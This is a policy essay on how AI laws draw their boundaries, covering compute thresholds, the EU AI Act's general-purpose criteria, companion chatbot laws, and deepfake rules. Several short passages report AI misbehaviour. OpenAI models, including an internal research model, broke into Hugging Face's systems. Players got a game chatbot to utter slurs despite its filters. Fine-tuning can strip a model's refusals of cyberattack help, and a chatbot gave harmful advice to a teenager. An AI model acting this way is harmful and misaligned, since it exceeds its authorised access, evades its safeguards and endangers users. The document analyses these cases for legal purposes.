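A law aimed at a few companies can specify their characteristics directly. Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan, a law professor, proposed this in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), with a developer's spending on AI research and development as a possible trigger. They argued that much of the risk comes from how a company behaves across all its work, including how it guards its models and uses them internally, rather than from the properties of one model. A company above the limit would be responsible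 for its small models as well as its large ones, so Model D would be covered regardless of its size if it came from such a company.

Spending also tracks risk more closely than revenue does. Model B's developer has few sales but spends heavily on training, so a spending test would cover it, while California's revenue test does not. Revenue is easier to measure, because accountants already calculate it, whereas a company and a regulator might disagree about which salaries and chips count as AI research spending. Under SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act, a large company owes the full duties only if it has also trained a model using more than 10²⁶ operations.

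An entity-based rule is also underbroad because it misses a small company that builds a dangerous model cheaply, which falling costs make more likely. It also covers everything a large developer does, including harmless projects, unless its duties distinguish among them.

### Testing abilities directly

A law could mostly avoid using training compute as a proxy by covering models based on what they can do. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) defines frontier AI as general-purpose models and systems whose performance is at most a year behind the best on a broad set of benchmarks. Model D would qualify if Model B did, and a large model would stop qualifying once it fell too far behind. The definition also covers systems, which matters because software added around a model can make it more capable.

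But a developer cannot know before training how well its model will score, or how well competitors' models will score by the time of release. General performance is also still a proxy for risk, since a model can be excellent at translation and history without being able to help with a weapon, and a biology model can be dangerous with no general abilities.

Regulators could test for specific dangers instead, such as whether a model helps beginners plan a biological attack. This tracks risk most closely, but nobody knows whether the law applies until the tests are done, and the results depend on how hard the testers try to bring out a model's abilities. Heim and Koessler therefore wanted tests to follow the compute filter, not replace it. In *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025) considered setting limits on risk itself,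 but noted that estimates for rare catastrophes may give a very broad range and no clear line.

OpenAI's leaders have suggested a measure between compute and these tests. On November 30, 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that AI companies agree on a series of limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, with proof of adequate safeguards required before passing each one. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested *perplexity* as the measure, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*.

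Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and lower is better. If a model assigns probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 to the correct tokens in a three-token passage, their geometric mean is the cube root of their product, 1/64, which is 1/4. The perplexity is the inverse, 4, which means the model was on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens.

Using perplexity as the trigger would remove the first of the three imperfect links between compute and risk. Compute matters only because it tends to reduce prediction error, which perplexity measures directly. A developer that found a more efficient way to train would get a better score, so it could not stay under the limit just by using fewer operations. Prediction would still be only loosely linked to ability, and ability to risk.

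Jared Kaplan of Anthropic, who led some of the early research on how prediction improves with compute, published his company's figures on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* and offered to collaborate. But he objected that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable, is easy to game, and would push companies toward more reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning can make a model much better at writing software or carrying out long tasks without improving its predictions of ordinary text. A company near a perplexity limit could keep increasing its model's abilities this way without crossing it. California's and New York's thresholds are cruder, but they count the computation spent on reinforcement learning.

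## When does a model count as general-purpose?

The AI Act's threshold of 10²⁵ floating-point operations applies only to general-purpose AI models. The Act's duties for model providers don't apply to the provider of a weather model trained with ten times that much computation, but several probably apply to the provider of a text model trained with a tenth of the threshold.

Every provider of a general-purpose model must write technical documentation for the EU's AI Office and for companies that build on the model. It must also adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law and publish a summary of its training content. Providers based outside the EU must appoint a representative inside it. These duties are lighter than those for models with systemic risk, but a violation can lead to a fine of up to 3 percent of worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

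### Why generality is hard to test

Article 3(63) defines a general-purpose AI model as one that "displays significant generality", can competently perform "a wide range of distinct tasks" and can be built into a variety of other systems. The definition applies "regardless of the way the model is placed on the market", so a broadly capable model still counts if a company sells it as a recipe assistant. It excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market.

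There is no agreed way to count tasks. Translating from French and from German could be one task or two. A model that writes correct but clumsy English may or may not count as competent at writing.

In *A Framework for General-Purpose AI Model Categorisation*, a study for the Commission's research service, Burden, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) tried to turn the definition into a test. They listed 14 cognitive abilities, based partly on theories of human intelligence, and reduced them to four areas: attention and search, comprehension and expression, learning and abstraction, and quantitative and logical reasoning. Evaluators would score a model in each area and combine the scores into one number. The researchers compared several ways of combining the scores but did not choose one or set a pass mark.

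The choice of average can change the result. Suppose a model scores 90, 90 and 80 out of 100 in the first three areas but only 10 in reasoning. Its ordinary average is 67.5, its geometric mean is about 50, and its harmonic mean, which penalizes low scores most, is about 30. With a pass mark of 60, the model is general-purpose only if the evaluators use the ordinary average. Article 3(63) does not settle whether a "wide range" of tasks can have such a large gap.

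### The 10²³ criterion

The Commission chose a much simpler test. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), two facts together indicate that a model is general-purpose:

- Its training took more than 10²³ FLOP.
- It can generate language, including code and speech, or can generate images or video from text.

The 10²³ FLOP figure comes from recital 98, which says that models with at least a billion parameters, trained on a large amount of data, should count as general. By the usual formula, a model with exactly a billion parameters reaches 10²³ FLOP after training on about 17 trillion tokens. The second condition favors language because a model can use it to communicate, store knowledge and reason. The Commission conceded that training compute is "an imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities", but it wanted a test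 that small developers could apply easily.

The April 2025 draft had set the figure at 10²², according to *EU Commission* (2025), a comparison of the two versions by the law firm Orrick. At that level, a billion-parameter model would have qualified after training on 1.7 trillion tokens. The Commission raised the figure because several of its example models below 10²³ came from universities and nonprofit groups, which had trained them only for research. It decided that these did not represent the models the Act should cover.

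The higher figure removed some overbreadth, though perhaps less than it seems. The rules apply only to models supplied in the course of a commercial activity, so many of the academic models may already have been outside them. The change probably helps small companies more, since their models can also fall between 10²² and 10²³.

The Commission accepts that the criterion can be wrong in either direction. A model that meets it is not general-purpose if, "exceptionally", it can perform only a narrow set of tasks, and one that falls short still counts if it is exceptionally broad. Orrick noted that the draft referred to a rebuttable presumption, while the final version calls the criterion only "indicative". The guidelines set out no procedure for claiming either exception. A provider that disputes *systemic* risk must notify the Commission and supply evidence, but one that considers its model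 too narrow to be general-purpose can apparently just act on that view and defend it if the Commission asks.

### Large models with narrow abilities

The European Commission gave several examples of models that would fall outside the definition if they could do only one kind of work, even though they used 10²⁴ FLOP, ten times the criterion.

| Model | Does it meet the criterion? | Why it is not general-purpose |
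|---|---|---|
| Transcribes speech | Yes, because it generates text | It only transcribes |
| Reads text aloud | Yes, because it generates speech | It only converts text to speech |
| Composes songs from a text prompt with lyrics | Yes, because the singing is speech | It only makes music |
| Increases the resolution of images | Yes, according to the Commission | It only sharpens existing images |
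| Models the weather | No | It has no listed kind of output, and its tasks are narrow |
| Plays chess or video games | No | It has no listed kind of output, and its tasks are narrow |

The image example does not quite fit the Commission's wording. The criterion refers to models that generate images from text, but a program that sharpens a blurry photo starts from the photo, so it should fail the criterion as the weather model does. Either way, the program does not count as general-purpose, but a developer of another image tool could be unsure whether it needs to justify an exception.

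The Commission counts text-to-image models as potentially general-purpose because they can produce a wide range of pictures. It treats the song generator as limited to a narrow set of tasks, although a music model can likewise produce a lullaby, an advertising jingle or a film score. If the model is not general-purpose, its provider does not have to adopt a copyright policy or publish a summary of the training content, even if it trained the model entirely on commercial recordings. Ordinary copyright law still applies, but musicians would have a harder time finding out whether the company had used their work.

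Generality is a sensible trigger for the documentation duty, because many different companies may build on a broad model and need to know its limits. It is a poor proxy for copyright risk, which depends on what the model was trained on. Because the Act uses the same definition for both purposes, its copyright rules are underbroad and miss some narrow models that pose copyright risk.

### Changing someone else's model

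Many companies adapt a model that another company trained. A law firm might fine-tune one on its contracts. Under the Act's recitals, such changes can produce a new model, but the Act does not specify when. If every change produced a new model, the law firm would have to document its version, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data.

The European Commission treats a company that modifies a model as its provider only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The indicative test is whether the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute.

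Suppose the original model has 8 billion parameters and its developer trained it on 15 trillion tokens, which takes 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP. A third of that is 2.4 × 10²³. If the law firm fine-tunes all the parameters on 100 million tokens of contracts, it uses

6 × (8 × 10⁹) × 10⁸ = 4.8 × 10¹⁸ FLOP,

which is one fifty-thousandth of the limit. To reach the limit, the firm would need 5 trillion tokens, a third of what the original developer used. The test leaves out practically all ordinary fine-tuning, and the Commission acknowledged that few modifications currently meet it.

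A company that does cross the limit has to document only its own changes and data, unless the model has systemic risk. In that case, the company takes on all the duties that apply to such models.

The Commission added a fallback for companies that cannot find out or estimate the original model's training compute. They compare the compute used for their modification with a third of 10²³ FLOP, or a third of 10²⁵ FLOP if the original model has systemic risk. In the example, the fallback limit is 3.3 × 10²² FLOP, about a seventh of the limit based on the model's actual training compute. A company that adapts a large model without knowing its training compute could become a provider after using much less compute than one that knows it.

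The test can also miss small changes with large effects. A short round of fine-tuning may be enough to make a model stop refusing to help with cyberattacks. This arguably changes the model's risk significantly, and the Commission could say so because the one-third figure is only indicative. But the company that made the change would see that it was far below that figure and might not check whether the risk had changed.

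In *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models*, Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues (2025) considered measuring changes in behavior directly, by comparing the two versions' abilities or their answers to the same questions. This would catch the change in the cyberattack example if the questions covered it. But they found it hard to say how much change makes a new model, and called for experiments on whether measures such as compute predict changes in behavior. Testing behavior would also take the law firm more work than doing a multiplication.

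The one-third test applies only to those who modify a model that someone else developed. The Commission regards everything the original developer does after the first large training run as part of the same model's life, however much computation it takes. The developer must still meet its duties, which include keeping the documentation up to date as the model changes.

### The open-source exemption

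Developers who release a model openly do not have to write the technical documentation or appoint an EU representative. To qualify, they must let anyone use, change and share the model, and must publish its parameters and information on its design and use. The Act's reasoning is that open models help research and business, and that publishing this information already makes them transparent.

The exemption does not cover the copyright policy or the summary of training content, because a model's parameters reveal little about the data used to train it. The exemption also does not apply to models with systemic risk.

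The European Commission reads "free and open-source" strictly. The table assumes that the developer has published everything required.

| Terms of release | Exempt? |
|---|---|
| Anyone may use, change and share the model but must credit the developer | Yes |
| The same, and the developer sells optional support | Yes |
| The license bans uses that seriously endanger public safety | Yes, if the ban is proportionate and does not discriminate |
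| Research use only | No |
| Companies with many users need a separate license | No |
| Free for universities, but businesses must pay | No |
| Users must provide personal data that the developer exploits commercially | No |

Developers can reasonably object that some of these conditions have little to do with transparency. A model that is free for everyone except the largest companies can be as transparent as one that is free for all, but only the second is exempt. The Commission's reading makes more sense as a way to reward models that anyone can use commercially.

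Developers of the largest open models complain that they must assess and reduce systemic risks throughout a model's life but cannot withdraw or update copies that people have already downloaded. The difficulty is real, but it is also a reason for caution before release, and being able to inspect a model's parameters does not make it less dangerous.

One objection to the exemption is that it deprives other companies of information they need. The documentation would describe how the developer trained and tested the model and what the tests found, and a company that builds a medical chatbot cannot work this out from the model's billions of parameters. The requirement to publish the model's capabilities and limitations partly makes up for the loss, but a list of limitations is not the same as test results. The company also has to trust a developer that may have no office or representative in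 the EU.

### A small model with broad abilities

The European Commission examined several models to set its criterion, including an unnamed language model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion training tokens. Its training took about 7.5 × 10²² FLOP, so it falls short of the criterion. Another model has only 600 million parameters but 36 trillion training tokens, which comes to 1.3 × 10²³ FLOP, so it qualifies. Recital 98 suggests the opposite result for both, because only the first model has at least a billion parameters.

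Suppose the larger of these two models can draft letters, translate, write simple programs and answer questions about history. It is then general-purpose under Article 3(63), even though its training compute is below the figure. But its provider has little reason to take on the duties voluntarily, and may believe that being below the figure exempts the model, so the Commission would have to notice the model and test it.

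Distillation and more efficient training are likely to make such models more common. When a developer distills a large model into a small one, the Commission does not count the computation that went into the large one. The Commission could lower the figure without new legislation, but returning to 10²² would again cover the research models it wanted to leave out. It has said that it may later use benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions, to identify general-purpose models. Benchmarks would suit this case better, but they would bring the difficulties that Burden and colleagues ran into.

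### A scientific model that also writes

A hypothetical laboratory trains a model with 10 billion parameters on 5 trillion tokens of protein data and 1 trillion tokens of scientific papers, so that biologists can ask it questions in English. Training takes 3.6 × 10²³ FLOP, and the model generates text, so it meets the criterion. The papers account for 6 × 10²² FLOP of this, but the Commission counts all of a model's training compute.

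The laboratory could argue that the model is as narrow as the transcription program. That argument would be convincing if the model could only explain proteins and produced nonsense when asked for a cover letter. The Commission took a similar view of a model that makes sound effects and can also produce speech, but cannot stay consistent through a brief conversation. But if the papers taught the protein model to summarize, translate and reason about most subjects, it is probably general-purpose. Selling it only to biologists would not change that, because the definition applies regardless of how a provider markets a model.

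Whether such a model counts as general-purpose has little to do with its most worrying use, designing a toxin. A version trained without the papers might be just as good at that, but the rules probably wouldn't cover it, even above 10²⁵ FLOP, because the Act's systemic-risk category includes only general-purpose models. Adding the ability to chat therefore brings a model under the law without necessarily making it more dangerous.

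### Enforcement since August 2026

On August 2, 2026, the Commission gained the power to enforce these rules, as Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026) reported. Models already on the market a year earlier have until August 2, 2027, to comply. The 10²³ criterion and the one-third test appear not to have changed since enforcement began. As of October, the Commission had not requested technical standards for general-purpose models, according to European Parliament Research.

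The Commission's first known inquiries are unlikely to clarify the definition's edges, because they concern companies whose main models are plainly general-purpose. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported in November that the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic for details of recent safety incidents. It also described an open letter in which civil society groups, members of the European Parliament and researchers complained that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves. They want the EU to be able to check such claims, including those about compute. A provider whose model falls just under 10²³ FLOP also calculates its own figure, and the Commission lets it use any method that it believes is accurate to within 30 percent.

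One of the incidents did raise a question about the definition. In July, OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI reported that a research model it used only internally had played the broadest confirmed role. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, asked whether the Act covers such models and warned companies not to assume that it doesn't.

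Article 3(63) excludes models used for research before they go on the market. But under the guidelines, a model counts as on the market if a company uses it in internal processes that are "essential for providing a product or service" to others, or that affect people's rights in the EU. A model that writes much of the code for a company's public chatbot might count as on the market, while one that researchers are still testing probably would not. The exclusion spares companies from documenting every failed prototype, but it can also leave out an unreleased model that can break into another company's systems.

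## Which chatbots do companion chatbot laws cover?

A growing number of US states now regulate chatbots because users grow attached to them. Lecher (2026) reports in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* that Adam Raine, a California teenager, died by suicide in 2025 after ChatGPT gave him harmful advice. In *The Chatbot Moment* (2026), the Future of Privacy Forum, a nonprofit that studies data policy, counted 13 lawsuits, most of them brought by parents of children who had harmed themselves or tried to after talking with chatbots. Lawsuits and official investigations have accused companies of designing chatbots to create emotional dependency and of leaving out basic safeguards such as age checks.

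A legislative analysis, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 1988* (2026), reports that about half of teenagers have used companion chatbots and 11 percent use them daily. Users also describe benefits, such as comfort at any hour without fear of judgment. A law that keeps young people away from these products therefore also keeps them from the benefits users have described, even when it covers only the intended products.

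*AI Companion Legislation in the United States*, by Irvin, Bhargava and Knox, reports that twelve states had passed laws on companion chatbots by July 2026. Legislators cannot easily define these chatbots by their technology, because a companion app and a homework helper may run on the same language model.

### Capability, behavior and intent

Gluck and Fryc (2026), in *Chatbot Definitional Approaches*, sorted the definitions of companion chatbots in state and federal bills into three types.

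The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (SB 243), signed in October 2025, is the model for definitions based on capability. It defines a companion chatbot as one that gives "adaptive, human-like responses" and is "capable of meeting a user's social needs". New York's 2025 law bases its definition on behavior. In Gluck and Fryc's summary, it covers chatbots that retain information from earlier conversations, ask unprompted questions about emotions and sustain dialogue on personal topics. The third type of definition is based on intent. The *GUARD Act* (2026), a U.S. Senate bill, originally covered chatbots "designed to encourage or facilitate" simulated friendship, companionship or therapeutic communication.

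A Utah bill, HB 286, would have covered chatbots that give human-like responses, are likely to attract minors and have at least one million monthly users. The bill did not mention companionship.

California's companion definition is the broadest of the three. The law firm ZwillGen concluded in *California Takes the Lead on AI ‘Companion Chatbot’ Regulation* (2025) that it probably covers most general-purpose language models, because a user can prompt one to act like a person even if its developer didn't mean it to be a friend. This resembles the FCC's reading of "capacity", under which every smartphone counted as an autodialer.

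Intent is easier than behavior for a company to know, but also easier to disguise. For example, a developer can market a flirtatious chatbot as a language tutor. Regulators can check behavior by reading transcripts, but a developer can avoid New York's definition by removing one of the three behaviors it requires. A chatbot that remembers a lonely teenager's secrets and discusses them for hours may fall outside the law if it never asks about her feelings unprompted.

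### Four chatbots under four tests

Four invented chatbots show how much the choice matters:

- **Companion app:** it plays a devoted friend, remembers its users and asks how they feel. It has 300,000 monthly users, many of them teenagers.
- **General assistant:** it helps 100 million people with work and school, and remembers earlier conversations. Some users confide in it.
- **Shop's help bot:** it answers questions about orders and returns for 200,000 customers a month.
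- **Game character:** it improvises its dialogue and remembers the player. Five million people, including many children, play the game each month.

| Chatbot | California: capability | New York: behavior | First GUARD Act: intent | Utah bill: minors and users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Companion app | Covered | Covered | Covered | Not covered |
| General assistant | Covered | Unclear | Depends on how its developer designed it | Covered |
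| Shop's help bot | Excluded if used only for customer service | Excluded | Not a companion | Not covered |
| Game character | Covered unless it meets the game exclusion | Covered if it shows all three behaviors | Covered if designed to befriend players | Covered |

Utah's test would exclude the kind of product that prompted these laws if it had too few users. Four such apps would have 1.2 million users between them, and the bill would cover none of them. Although the number of users is a reasonable measure of how many people a fault could harm, it is a poor guide to how likely the chatbot is to harm each user.

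A law against the risks of companion chatbots should also cover general assistants, even though California's law looks overbroad for including them because most people use them for ordinary tasks. Adam Raine was using ChatGPT, not an app sold as a friend. The Assembly committee pointed out that general assistants speak in the first person, use emotional language and recall earlier chats, and that some users have formed intense relationships with them.

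SB 243 also imposes fairly light duties. The operator needs a protocol for preventing suicide and self-harm content and referring users to crisis services. It must tell users the chatbot is not human if they would otherwise be misled. If it knows a user is a minor, it must remind that user every three hours to take a break and take reasonable steps to prevent sexually explicit images. A popular assistant should probably have most of these safeguards anyway. Lawsuits are the heavier burden, because an injured user can recover at least $1,000 per violation.

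The shop's help bot is less clearly excluded than the table suggests. Crowell & Moring's *California’s Chatbot Bill May Impose Substantial Compliance Burdens on Many Companies* warned that the definition might cover website chatbots with harmless purposes. SB 243 excludes a bot "used only for customer service", but does not specify whose use counts. A furniture store might use its bot only for customer service while a lonely customer chats with it every evening for company. The store can reduce the doubt by having the bot forget each customer when the chat ends, since it could then hardly sustain a relationship.

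California's exclusion for smart speakers has little effect because it covers only speakers that do not "sustain a relationship across multiple interactions", and those would probably fall outside the definition of a companion chatbot anyway. Colorado's first AI law had the same fault, because it excluded spreadsheets only when they were already harmless.

### Game characters

Video game characters used to speak only scripted lines. Developers are now connecting them to language models, so the characters can answer anything a player types or says and remember it in the next session. Such a character can meet the definition of a companion even if its developer only wanted to make a shopkeeper more convincing.

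Connecticut's Public Act 26-15, which began taking effect in phases on October 1, 2026, shows how hard it is to exclude them. It defines an AI companion as any AI with a natural-language interface that gives adaptive, human-like responses and "is able to sustain a relationship across multiple interactions". Unlike California's definition, this one does not mention social needs, so it is arguably even broader. The act then excludes a chatbot in a game if it meets three conditions:

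1. It is a feature of a video game or gaming system.
2. It gives only replies related to the game.
3. It "cannot discuss" mental health, self-harm or sexually explicit conduct, or keep up a dialogue on other topics unrelated to the game.

Irvin and colleagues, lawyers at a firm that advises game companies, read "cannot" as a technical requirement that a company could not meet with a content policy alone. Another part of the act supports this reading. It requires only "reasonable measures" to stop a companion from claiming to be human, so the drafters could have used that weaker wording here if they had wanted less than a guarantee.

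No developer can give that guarantee for a character that runs on a language model. In May 2025, Epic Games added an AI version of Darth Vader to Fortnite, using Google's Gemini model and a synthetic copy of the actor James Earl Jones's voice. Almost immediately, players got the character to swear and utter slurs. None of the reported remarks concerned the topics on Connecticut's list, but the same tricks might have worked for those topics too. Even if a filter stopped 99.9 percent of attempts to get a character to discuss them, 1,000 out of a million attempts would succeed, so the character would still be able to discuss topics the act rules out.

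A court might decide that a character with strong filters meets the condition. Until one does, a publisher that relies on the exclusion risks losing it whenever players find a new way around the filters. Irvin and colleagues also worried that regulators might not consider a character a "feature" of a game if another company's model generates its speech. That seems unlikely, because the exclusion does not depend on who built the technology.

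Their objection about subject matter is more serious. *That Dragon, Cancer* is a game by two parents about their four-year-old son's illness, and other well-known games deal with depression or suicide. If a developer gave such a game an AI character that could talk about the game's theme, the character would fail the third condition even if it never strayed from the story.

The condition could also discourage a useful safeguard. If a player says she wants to hurt herself, the safest response is for the character to take her seriously and direct her to a crisis line. But this arguably counts as discussing self-harm, so a publisher that wants to keep the exclusion has a reason to make the character change the subject. An exception for crisis referrals would remove the problem.

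A publisher that loses the exclusion must follow the rules for companion chatbots. It must detect signs of suicide risk and refer players to help, give parents tools to manage screen time, and keep the character from romantic or sexual interactions with minors. It must also take reasonable measures to stop the character from claiming to be human. Read literally, this last rule applies even to a medieval innkeeper who mentions his mother, because he implies that he is human. Irvin and colleagues expect small studios to struggle most with these costs, and some may go back to scripted dialogue.

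But some companion chatbot rules make sense for games too. Connecticut bans companions from feigning distress to keep a minor from leaving, and from soliciting purchases to maintain the relationship. A game character could do both, and a child might find the character harder to resist than an app because friends are playing too. The rule about claiming to be human makes much less sense for a character that everyone knows is fictional.

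California, Idaho, Oregon and Washington have similar game exclusions, while New York and Nebraska have none. New York's definition still leaves out some game characters, such as a shopkeeper who talks only about swords and doesn't ask players about their feelings. The developer doesn't have to prove that the character could never discuss anything else.

### California's veto and what followed

On the day he signed SB 243, Governor Newsom vetoed AB 1064, a much stricter bill. It would have barred companies from offering chatbots to anyone under 18 unless the companies could ensure the chatbots would not engage in sexual conversations or encourage self-harm, according to the Associated Press' *California governor signs laws aimed at protecting kids* (2026). Newsom argued that such broad restrictions might amount to banning minors from using chatbots.

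Newsom vetoed AB 1064 mainly because its duties differed so much from those in SB 243, which he signed. AB 1064 had the narrower definition. Gluck and Fryc classify it with New York's law, whose definition is narrower than SB 243's, and a cable industry group asked legislators this year to replace SB 243's definition with New York's. Since no company can ensure that a language model will never say something harmful, a strict reading of AB 1064 would have left companies little choice but to exclude minors. The bill had the same weakness as Connecticut's "cannot discuss" wording, with a much greater penalty for failure.

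Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote AB 1064, rejects the idea that society should accept this risk. When Newsom signed a new set of child safety laws in September 2026, she compared chatbots with cribs and car seats, which manufacturers must design to be safe, and said nobody had ever expected the same of the technology given to children. On this view, children should not have a product that a company cannot make safe for them. The comparison is persuasive for the worst harms, but unlike a crib, a chatbot has many uses, so a ban would also take away benefits such as help with algebra.

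One of the new laws, SB 1119, is a compromise that Bauer-Kahan co-wrote and OpenAI supported. Known as Adam's Law after Adam Raine, it lets minors keep using chatbots but limits their time, and it requires operators to alert parents when a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm.

SB 1119 also addresses a gap in SB 243, whose extra protections for minors apply only if the operator "knows" that a user is a minor. That gave companies a reason not to find out users' ages. According to *Adam's Law* (Eichen and Leong, 2026), SB 1119 requires operators either to determine every user's age or to give everyone the protections meant for minors. This covers children who would otherwise go unnoticed, but adults have to accept age checks or a chatbot restricted for teenagers.

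### How senators narrowed the GUARD Act

Congress is considering the ban that Newsom rejected. Senator Josh Hawley and 19 cosponsors from both parties introduced it as the GUARD Act in October 2025. The Senate Judiciary Committee rewrote the bill, then approved it unanimously at the end of April 2026.

| | As introduced | As amended |
|---|---|---|
| AI companion | Designed to encourage or facilitate simulated friendship or emotional interaction | Simulates a relationship or emotional interaction, and shows affection, responds to emotional disclosures or plays a lasting character |
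| Who must verify their age | Users of nearly every chatbot | Users of AI companions |
| Minors | May not use AI companions | May not use AI companions |
| Notice that the chatbot is not human | At the start and every 30 minutes | At the start |
| Maximum civil penalty | $100,000 per violation | $250,000 per violation |

The change to age verification narrowed the bill most. Under the first version, an adult would have needed an account and proof of age to ask a search engine's chatbot about train times. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, pointed out that the requirement would cover chatbots ranging from customer-service bots to search assistants. In *The GUARD Act Isn’t Targeting Dangerous AI*, it also warned that the bill could bar a high school student from using a homework tool for algebra. That warning was somewhat overstated for a plain homework tool, because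 the bill banned minors only from companion chatbots, but a tutor designed to be warm and friendly might have counted as one.

The amendment also removed the words "designed to" from the definition, so the federal bill now defines companions mainly by their behavior, and a developer cannot avoid coverage by denying that it meant to create a friend. But a chatbot may qualify if it "engages in interactions involving emotional disclosures from the user", which nearly any assistant does when a teenager mentions her parents' divorce.

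The main limit is that the chatbot must simulate "a sustained interpersonal relationship or emotional interaction". It is unclear whether "sustained" applies to both "relationship" and "interaction". One sympathetic exchange might be enough if it applies only to "relationship", but not if it applies to both. The Supreme Court had to resolve a similar question about the autodialer law. Legislators could settle this one before the bill passes by adding a comma or repeating a word.

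In its response to the amended bill, EFF accepted that the committee had addressed some of its broadest concerns but argued that a customer-service bot could still be covered if it responded kindly to a frustrated customer. The bill excludes chatbots that give only contextualized replies and are "unable to respond on a range of topics" outside a narrow purpose. An old-fashioned help bot meets this condition, but one built on a general model may not, because it may be able to discuss other topics. The Darth Vader chatbot might not meet Connecticut's condition for the same reason.

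The amended GUARD Act has no exclusion for games, and its definition of a companion includes a chatbot with a lasting persona that presents itself as a "fictional character". A wizard in a game who befriends the player over many sessions fits this description well. The bill would require the game's publisher to keep minors away from the wizard, whereas Connecticut's act would require the publisher to add safeguards.

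EFF's other objections concern the duties. Companies would have to verify age through identity documents, financial accounts or similar records, which many people lack or don't want to share. Parents could not consent on a child's behalf, so a parent serving overseas could not simply set up an AI storyteller for a young child. Small developers might block all young users to avoid penalties of $250,000 per violation. *The GUARD Act Fails to Guard Kids’ Best Interests on AI Companions* (2026), from the technology policy think tank ITIF, added that minors could lose companions that serve as tutors or coaches.

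The sponsors argue that the harm is serious enough to justify a ban. Hawley shared testimony from victims' families with the committee and said that no amount of profit justified destroying families, Medill (2026) reported. According to the bill's findings, companions can manipulate emotions and exploit children's developmental vulnerabilities. If the harm is attachment, a reminder that the companion is a machine may not help, because the child may already know and not care. This is the best argument for a ban over notices like California's, but it applies much more to products built to create attachment than to an assistant that occasionally offers sympathy.

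Hawley also said the bill would not affect schools that use chatbots for education, although K-12 Dive reported concern about a "gray area" for tutoring chatbots that take on a persona. The amended text partly supports him, since it applies only to companies that make chatbots "publicly available to end consumers". It probably doesn't cover a tutoring chatbot licensed only to schools, but it may cover the same chatbot if it is also offered in an app store.

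The committee sent the bill to the full Senate on May 11. The Senate had not voted on it by late June and does not appear to have done so by early December. The House passed its own package of child safety measures in June. Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel* reported in August that another Senate committee had approved four competing proposals, some of which concern chatbots.

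### The assistants people confide in

Exemptions meant for office software can also exempt chatbots that people confide in. New York excludes tools for efficiency and research, and a company could describe its general assistant as one. California's exclusion for productivity tools is safer because it applies to chatbots used "only" for such purposes, so an assistant that writes reports and also comforts its user would not qualify.

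The Future of Privacy Forum noted that many bills fail to specify whether an exclusion depends on a chatbot's primary purpose. A primary-purpose test would exempt the furniture store's bot, which exists mainly to handle orders, even if a lonely customer uses it for company. But it would probably also exempt the general assistant, because its primary purpose would still be work even if 2 percent of its 100 million users confided in it. Those 2 million people would be more than six times the number who use the companion app in the earlier example.

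Other bills exempt chatbots housed within another service. In March 2026, Transformer's *Six states, one playbook* examined similar bills in six states and found this exemption in all but Georgia's. It could spare companies such as Meta and Google, which build chatbots into products people already use. Google had supported the bills in Hawaii, Nebraska and Arizona. In September, McQue's *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws* (2026) reported that technology companies were still seeking wording to exempt some of their key products.

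An exemption for chatbots inside larger apps covers a full assistant in a messaging app as well as a small feature, such as a chatbot in a mapping app that suggests restaurants. There is a reasonable case for exempting the small feature. But a teenager who confides in the messaging app's assistant faces the same risk as one who confides in a separate chatbot app, and she may be more likely to try the assistant because it appears beside her friends' messages.

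## Do deepfake laws reach satire and ordinary editing?

Deepfake laws target images, sound and video that show people doing or saying things they never did. Parodies do that too, and phones alter nearly every photo they take, so a definition based on altered media can cover parodies and ordinary photos. US courts can strike down a law that restricts too much speech, as one did in 2025 with California's main law on election deepfakes.

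Someone who challenges a law in a US court normally has to show that it violates their own rights. The overbreadth doctrine makes an exception for speech. A court can strike down an entire law if it restricts a substantial amount of protected speech compared with everything the law may legitimately restrict. The challenger can win even if a narrower law could have punished their own speech. Courts allow this because people may keep quiet to avoid a lawsuit, so the law's wording can do harm before anyone enforces it.

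The test is demanding. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court told judges to work out everything a law covers, decide which applications violate the First Amendment, and weigh those against the rest. Cooley's *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2026) describes a March ruling in which a federal appeals court found that a challenge to the coverage definition in California's Age-Appropriate Design Code Act failed this test.

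### The Harris parody

In July 2024 Christopher Kohls, who makes political videos as "Mr Reagan", posted a mock campaign ad for Vice President Kamala Harris in which an AI copy of her voice called her "the ultimate diversity hire". Kohls labeled the video a parody, but Governor Newsom denounced it, and on September 17 he signed two laws on deceptive election content. Kohls sued within minutes, according to Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's *Kohls v. Bonta* (2024), a page by his lawyers.

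One of the two laws, the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 2839* (2024), applied to people who distribute such content. Its definition covered media "intentionally digitally created or modified," with or without AI, so that a reasonable person would mistake it for an authentic record. It did not reach ordinary editing, because it excluded minor changes such as adjusting brightness or removing background noise.

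AB 2839 banned knowingly distributing this content "with malice" in the 120 days before an election. The ban applied if the content showed a candidate doing or saying something they had not done or said, and was reasonably likely to harm a candidate's reputation or electoral prospects. None of these conditions excluded parody. "Malice" meant only knowing that the content was false or recklessly disregarding the truth, and parodists always know that their content is false. Political satire could also meet the harm condition, because it usually aims to make a candidate look bad.

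The law exempted satire only if it carried a label saying that it "has been manipulated for purposes of satire or parody". In a video, the label had to stay on screen throughout, in letters at least as large as any other text.

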